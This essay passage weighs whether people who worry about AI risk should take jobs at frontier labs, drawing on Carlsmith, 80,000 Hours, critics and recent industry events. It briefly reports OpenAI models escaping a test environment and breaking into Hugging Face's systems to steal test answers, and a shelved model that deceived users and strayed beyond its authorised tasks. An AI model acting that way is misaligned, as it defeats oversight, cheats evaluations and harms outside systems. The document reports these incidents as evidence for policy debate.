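The table assumes that neither side wants to win more than it wants safety. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each laboratory would race whatever it expected the other to do. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance doesn't help and only a change in the payoffs, such as enforcement, will. Holden Karnofsky's view that most developers simply want to win suggests that some of them are in this position.

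### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to work on Claude's character, and later helped to write *Claude's Constitution*. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he estimates that the technology that Anthropic and similar companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important role in that, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

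He also writes that the only viable justifications for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, appeal to the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways instead". He does not think that better medicine or economic growth can currently justify the risk. In his view, even someone entirely selfish would probably do better to wait at least a few years while researchers learned how to make it safe. He adds that people can misuse the "someone else will" argument, for example when they really mean "I want to be part of the action".

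If Carlsmith is right, a company can defend trying to build superintelligence only if it has a rival. He accepts that a wiser and better coordinated world would therefore forbid every company, including Anthropic, to build it until people understood far better how to do so safely, and he supports such a ban. But he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone today, and in the table above, a laboratory that stops while its rival races gets the worst result. He grants that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out anyway, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

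Some decision theorists would object that Anthropic isn't choosing alone. Douglas Hofstadter discussed what he called superrationality in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). If two players reason the same way, they will reach the same decision, so each should make the choice that would be best if both made it. On this view, a company should stop because companies that think as it does will then stop too, even if they never communicate.

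Carlsmith replies that this works only for players whose decisions are linked to yours. Some current and potential developers say they would refuse to join even a coordinated policy of avoiding the race. Their attitude is "I'll just charge ahead regardless", so Anthropic's reasoning doesn't carry over to theirs. He notes that some decision theories might require Anthropic to follow the policy these rivals would choose if they had better values, but he finds that less natural.

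His reply shows that careful companies can't end the race by stopping, but not how much they would slow it down. Many researchers at several companies reason as Carlsmith does, so the superrational question is what would happen if all of them stayed out. Karnofsky guessed that the race would slow slightly and worse people would be in charge. If he is right, even a superrational researcher might join. But if the race would slow a lot, determined rivals are a much weaker excuse for joining.

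Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, but says his decision to work there does not depend on that belief. He writes that an employee by default strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so working for a harmful one is usually harmful, though one person's work there can still do good. He does not fully settle whether taking such a job is then morally permissible. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including the safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, are right to work at Anthropic. Because that intuition is about safety work, it offers little support to a colleague whose job is to make the models more powerful.

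One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of convoluted reasoning. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the arguments differently. The first commenter's better objection was that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, which was to work for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Determined rivals may be a reason for Anthropic not to close, but Carlsmith could have declined to join without the company closing. He says in the essay that people inside a company can promote restraint too, and that he may be wrong about where he is most useful. A third commenter asked what conditions would make it right for Anthropic to drop out, and Carlsmith doesn't give any in the essay.

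### Would the rivals race regardless?

A year later, several of Anthropic's main rivals said publicly that they wanted to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

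If these leaders mean what they say, they are in something like an assurance game, and "they would race anyway" is true of them only until someone arranges an agreement. That weakens Carlsmith's premise where it matters most, since these companies are the most likely to build superintelligence first. But supporting a slowdown commits them to little until it becomes law. A leader who hoped to win the race could also support a slowdown, expecting it to fail or to hold back competitors more.

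The leaders have also agreed to much less than Carlsmith wants. Amodei opposes a general pause, and a wait of 60 to 90 days is much less restrictive than a ban that lasts until people know how to build superintelligence safely. A company could sincerely support the wait without supporting the ban.

Carlsmith's premise also requires only one determined rival that is able to carry on. The founders of Mechanize are determined, but they do not build frontier models. Chinese developers are a more serious test, since they are close behind and a promise by four men who run American companies does not bind them. Those four also cannot pass a law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

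## Does working inside a lab buy influence over safety?

### Better me than someone else

An engineer who can't stop the AI race may still hope to make one company more careful by taking a job that would otherwise go to someone less worried about the risk. For that engineer, the fact that someone else would fill the job is a reason to apply rather than just an excuse.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who always advises software engineers against working at frontier companies, finds three assumptions in this reasoning:

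1. You will do capabilities work no better than the engineer the company would otherwise hire.
2. Your work will make the company noticeably safer.
3. You could not do more good outside, because there is no hope of effective government policy on AI.

The critic accepts that you may be no better than your substitute, but would not want humanity's future to depend on being mediocre at a job. The critic also doubts that you would make the company safer. Safety researchers face pressure to help with the next product. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, and companies will probably keep their most alarming information from junior staff. Many people who tried to make OpenAI safer left. The critic thinks giving up on government is a mistake, because many policymakers privately worry about AI, the American public largely supports regulation, and a crisis could change policy quickly.

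The assumptions about skill and safety also conflict. As one expert told 80,000 Hours, criticism is "far more powerful coming from a high performer". Managers have little reason to listen to an engineer they could easily replace. If she is so hard to replace that they will listen to her, she is also speeding up the work.

Under the invented figures used earlier, an average engineer who brings transformative AI forward by 26 minutes would break even if her influence lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in two million. A top researcher who brings it forward by nine days would have to lower that chance by about one in 4,000.

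### What the experts disagree about

80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people with a range of views whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied, before GPT-4 came out. With so few replies, the reasons people gave are more useful than a count of who was for and against.

The experts most opposed to such jobs think safety researchers are running out of time. One argues that bringing AI closer does far more harm than an insider's knowledge and influence can offset, and that each person who accepts a job weakens the message conscientious people could send by all refusing. Another says a talented person who chooses safety work over capabilities work has twice the effect, because they slow capabilities work and speed up safety work.

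Some experts worry more about who learns of the results. One objects to publishing advances and to anything that makes AI companies look profitable, because both draw more people into the race. That expert would accept a job at a company that keeps its research private and doesn't push the frontier. Another thinks a careful team could do capabilities research in strict secrecy, but warns that teams that promise secrecy "when it matters" tend to publish enough beforehand for others to follow.

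The experts who are more favourable to working in a lab often point to what a newcomer learns. One thinks the skills a junior employee gains probably do more good than their small contribution to capabilities does harm. The same expert warns against raising money or creating publicity for a company, because this speeds up progress and teaches little that is useful for safety work. Several also doubt that one can cleanly separate capabilities from safety. For example, getting a language model to follow instructions better makes it more useful but doesn't greatly improve its understanding of the world, which is the ability many researchers fear most.

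One expert would support taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job is very senior. Another thinks safety ideas will have to catch on in ordinary engineering teams, so it helps to have sympathetic people there. A third cares most about trust between the leading companies. This expert considers a capabilities job worthwhile if you can, without deception, lower your company's estimate of the chance that a rival would turn on it after building transformative AI first by one percentage point, though a tenth of a point might not be enough. Nobody could measure such a change, but it would build the kind of trust that the two laboratories in the assurance game lacked.

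A junior employee may therefore learn a lot but have little chance of changing the company. Senior employees have more influence, but they usually also do more to speed up capabilities work.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours used this survey and two later ones for its career review of frontier AI companies. It published the review in June 2023 and revised it substantially in August 2024, after becoming more worried about the companies. It has made smaller updates since, but its recommendation is still "it's complicated".

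In its review, 80,000 Hours says that some jobs in safety research, governance and information security are, it thinks, among the most valuable anywhere, even at a company that does harm overall. The vast majority of jobs, including those in sales and human resources, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI progress. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid these unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping the company. It recommends some of the safety, governance and security jobs, but mostly for the work itself. It says the wish to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to work there, though influence can be a bonus.

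80,000 Hours gives more urgent advice to people who already work at AI companies. Its 2026 guide *What should you do next?* tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Automation may be one reason, since a company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to listen to them. The guide gives three examples from OpenAI. Employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Leung and Kokotajlo did this work after leaving OpenAI, so their examples are better evidence for gaining experience at a company than for changing it from within.

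### The case for joining

Safety researchers inside a company can use stronger models, more computing power and better experimental equipment than most outsiders. They also know more about what the company plans to build. Someone studying whether a new model deceives its users, for example, would prefer to test it months before its release. Employees also build career capital, which 80,000 Hours considers especially valuable early in a career. The Forum critic is less impressed by this benefit, because anyone good enough for a research job at a frontier company can probably do good research elsewhere. Some outside safety organisations also offer relevant experience, without the same risk of speeding up capabilities.

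Carlsmith's broader case for Anthropic is that frontier companies are unusually able to do certain useful things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can study frontier models and share the results, demonstrate alarming behaviour, set an example for the industry, and argue for regulation with the authority of a developer. It could also use its AI systems for safety research at the right moment. He expects these benefits to outweigh the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race, and the industry seems worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic.

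He admits that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If many of them would be doing safety research at universities, charities or government institutes, the world without Anthropic looks better. He also distrusts any argument that depends on the company doing good at a crippling cost to its business. This limit is serious because the decisions that would reduce the risk most, such as abandoning a dangerous model or leaving the race, might be the most expensive.

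### How a company can change its employees

Employees of an AI company may experience value drift, meaning that their surroundings and incentives, rather than good arguments, change their aims. One expert in the survey imagines someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there, comes to admire the technology and ends up thinking the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. This expert advises keeping friends who worry about the risk. Another has noticed that people at such companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and would like safety researchers to spend some of their time working elsewhere.

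Money can also keep some employees at a lab after they think they should leave, because they often receive shares in the company and their pay may reward them for staying longer. Carlsmith points out that a person who helps make safety decisions can directly affect the value of their own shares. He plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value.

Companies can also restrict what employees say. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Anthropic also had secret agreements of this kind but has since stopped enforcing them. Carlsmith negotiated his own terms before joining Anthropic. He needs approval to write publicly about his work there, but can otherwise publish what he likes if he makes clear that he speaks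 for himself. A junior applicant probably can't get the same terms.

Remmelt Ellen goes further than most critics, arguing in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) that even safety researchers do harm at these companies. Their methods help turn models into products, and their findings about dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. When competition intensifies, managers can move safety researchers to other work. A serious-looking safety programme also helps the company attract idealistic engineers and reassure politicians. Ellen also doubts that safety researchers can catch up while other engineers keep making the models more complex.

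80,000 Hours disagreed and replied that working at these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". Ellen answered that its job board advertised product and IT jobs there as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems, and that many applicants would click through without reading its warnings. 80,000 Hours had removed one such advertisement after an earlier complaint. Ellen's point about the job board is fair, because a warning in a long article doesn't help people who never open it.

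Some of Ellen's other objections also apply to safety research elsewhere, since companies can use what a university publishes. Her points about reassignment and the reassurance that safety staff provide apply more specifically to insiders. One commenter replied that the companies would be worse if nobody there cared about the risk, because beliefs within an organisation tend to converge and a persuasive colleague can shift them. But a single newcomer is more likely to move towards the company's view than to change it.

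Vitalik Buterin worries that people can use the argument to justify almost anything. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, he asks how hard it is to abuse a way of thinking to defend what you had already decided for other reasons. The claim to be "doing more from within" is easy to abuse, because an insider can say that any bad outcome would have been worse without her. Buterin recommends holding firm principles that clever arguments can't override and avoiding incentives that distort your judgement. He advises would-be safety researchers not to work for a company that speeds up fully autonomous frontier AI. That rule would exclude many of the safety jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends. Someone who rejects it needs evidence that insiders change what companies do.

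### What safety staff have changed

In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety measures it promised to adopt as its models became more dangerous. Over the following year OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced both, which makes the episode some of the best evidence that a careful company can improve its rivals' safety practices. But 80,000 Hours counts designing such policies as safety work, so the episode does little to support an engineer's case for building the models.

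Companies can also weaken these promises. Carlsmith mentions complaints that Anthropic trained more dangerous models before defining the warning signs it had promised to test for. Critics also say that it narrowed its requirement to protect its models from theft, excluding theft by employees with access to them. Carlsmith had not looked into the details and thought the changes might be reasonable, but he takes them as a sign of how little one can rely on voluntary policies.

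*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a harder test of OpenAI's framework in July 2026. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Several outside experts thought the models might have reached the "critical" level of risk, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether they had. It deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. The framework gave outsiders a standard for judging OpenAI, but OpenAI still decided whether it had met that standard.

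Safety researchers on OpenAI's "superalignment" team could not make the company keep its public promise to give 20% of its computing power to their research on controlling AI much more capable than people. In spring 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support, and reports said the team had not received the promised computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

That same spring, a public outcry made OpenAI abandon its non-disparagement agreements, something internal influence had not achieved. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for protection from retaliation for speaking about serious risks, as the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

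Safety tests had a more direct effect in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is the clearest case here of safety work stopping a release, but the delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that deceived its users.

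Within days of that news, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" but gave few details.

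The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to it was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its short-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026), they write that they followed the working norms of the time, and that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts as they used to.

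The evidence behind the dismissals is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished the researchers for outside contact that made its safety work more credible or dismissed them for mishandling information it had good reason to protect. Either way, the company decides how much its safety staff may share with an outside investigator.

### What the people who build the models have changed

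Engineers and researchers who build the models have shown that they can change a company's course, though the clearest example did not make OpenAI safer. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to hold the company to its mission, fired Sam Altman, accusing him of dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman appeared willing to take them to Microsoft. He soon returned as chief executive, and new members replaced most of the board. The employees' threat worked because OpenAI could not quickly replace so many people at once, even if it could have replaced almost any one of them.

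In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, OpenAI's chief research officer and Dario Amodei, as well as many safety researchers. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day it appeared, when it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

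This is the best evidence that people who build the models can use their standing to support safety. A chief scientist who says that companies may need to slow down is harder to dismiss than a safety researcher who says the same. But part of the idea came from safety staff. Korbak and colleagues credit the term "pacing" to Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on showing that its models are safe.

The statement also addressed the problem in the assurance game, where each company races because it expects the others to. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Google and OpenAI employees had used similar reasoning in another 2026 letter, on military AI. They argued that the government could play the companies off against each other only if "none of us know where the others stand", TechRadar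 reported in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask their own employers to slow down. Several company leaders called for a slowdown two months later, but Amodei had signed the July statement himself, so it is hard to say that employees persuaded him. The Hugging Face incident had also alarmed people across the industry just before the statement appeared.

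An engineer who takes a capabilities job to gain influence could sign the next such statement. Her signature would carry more weight if she became a chief scientist, but she would probably have to spend years making AI more powerful first.
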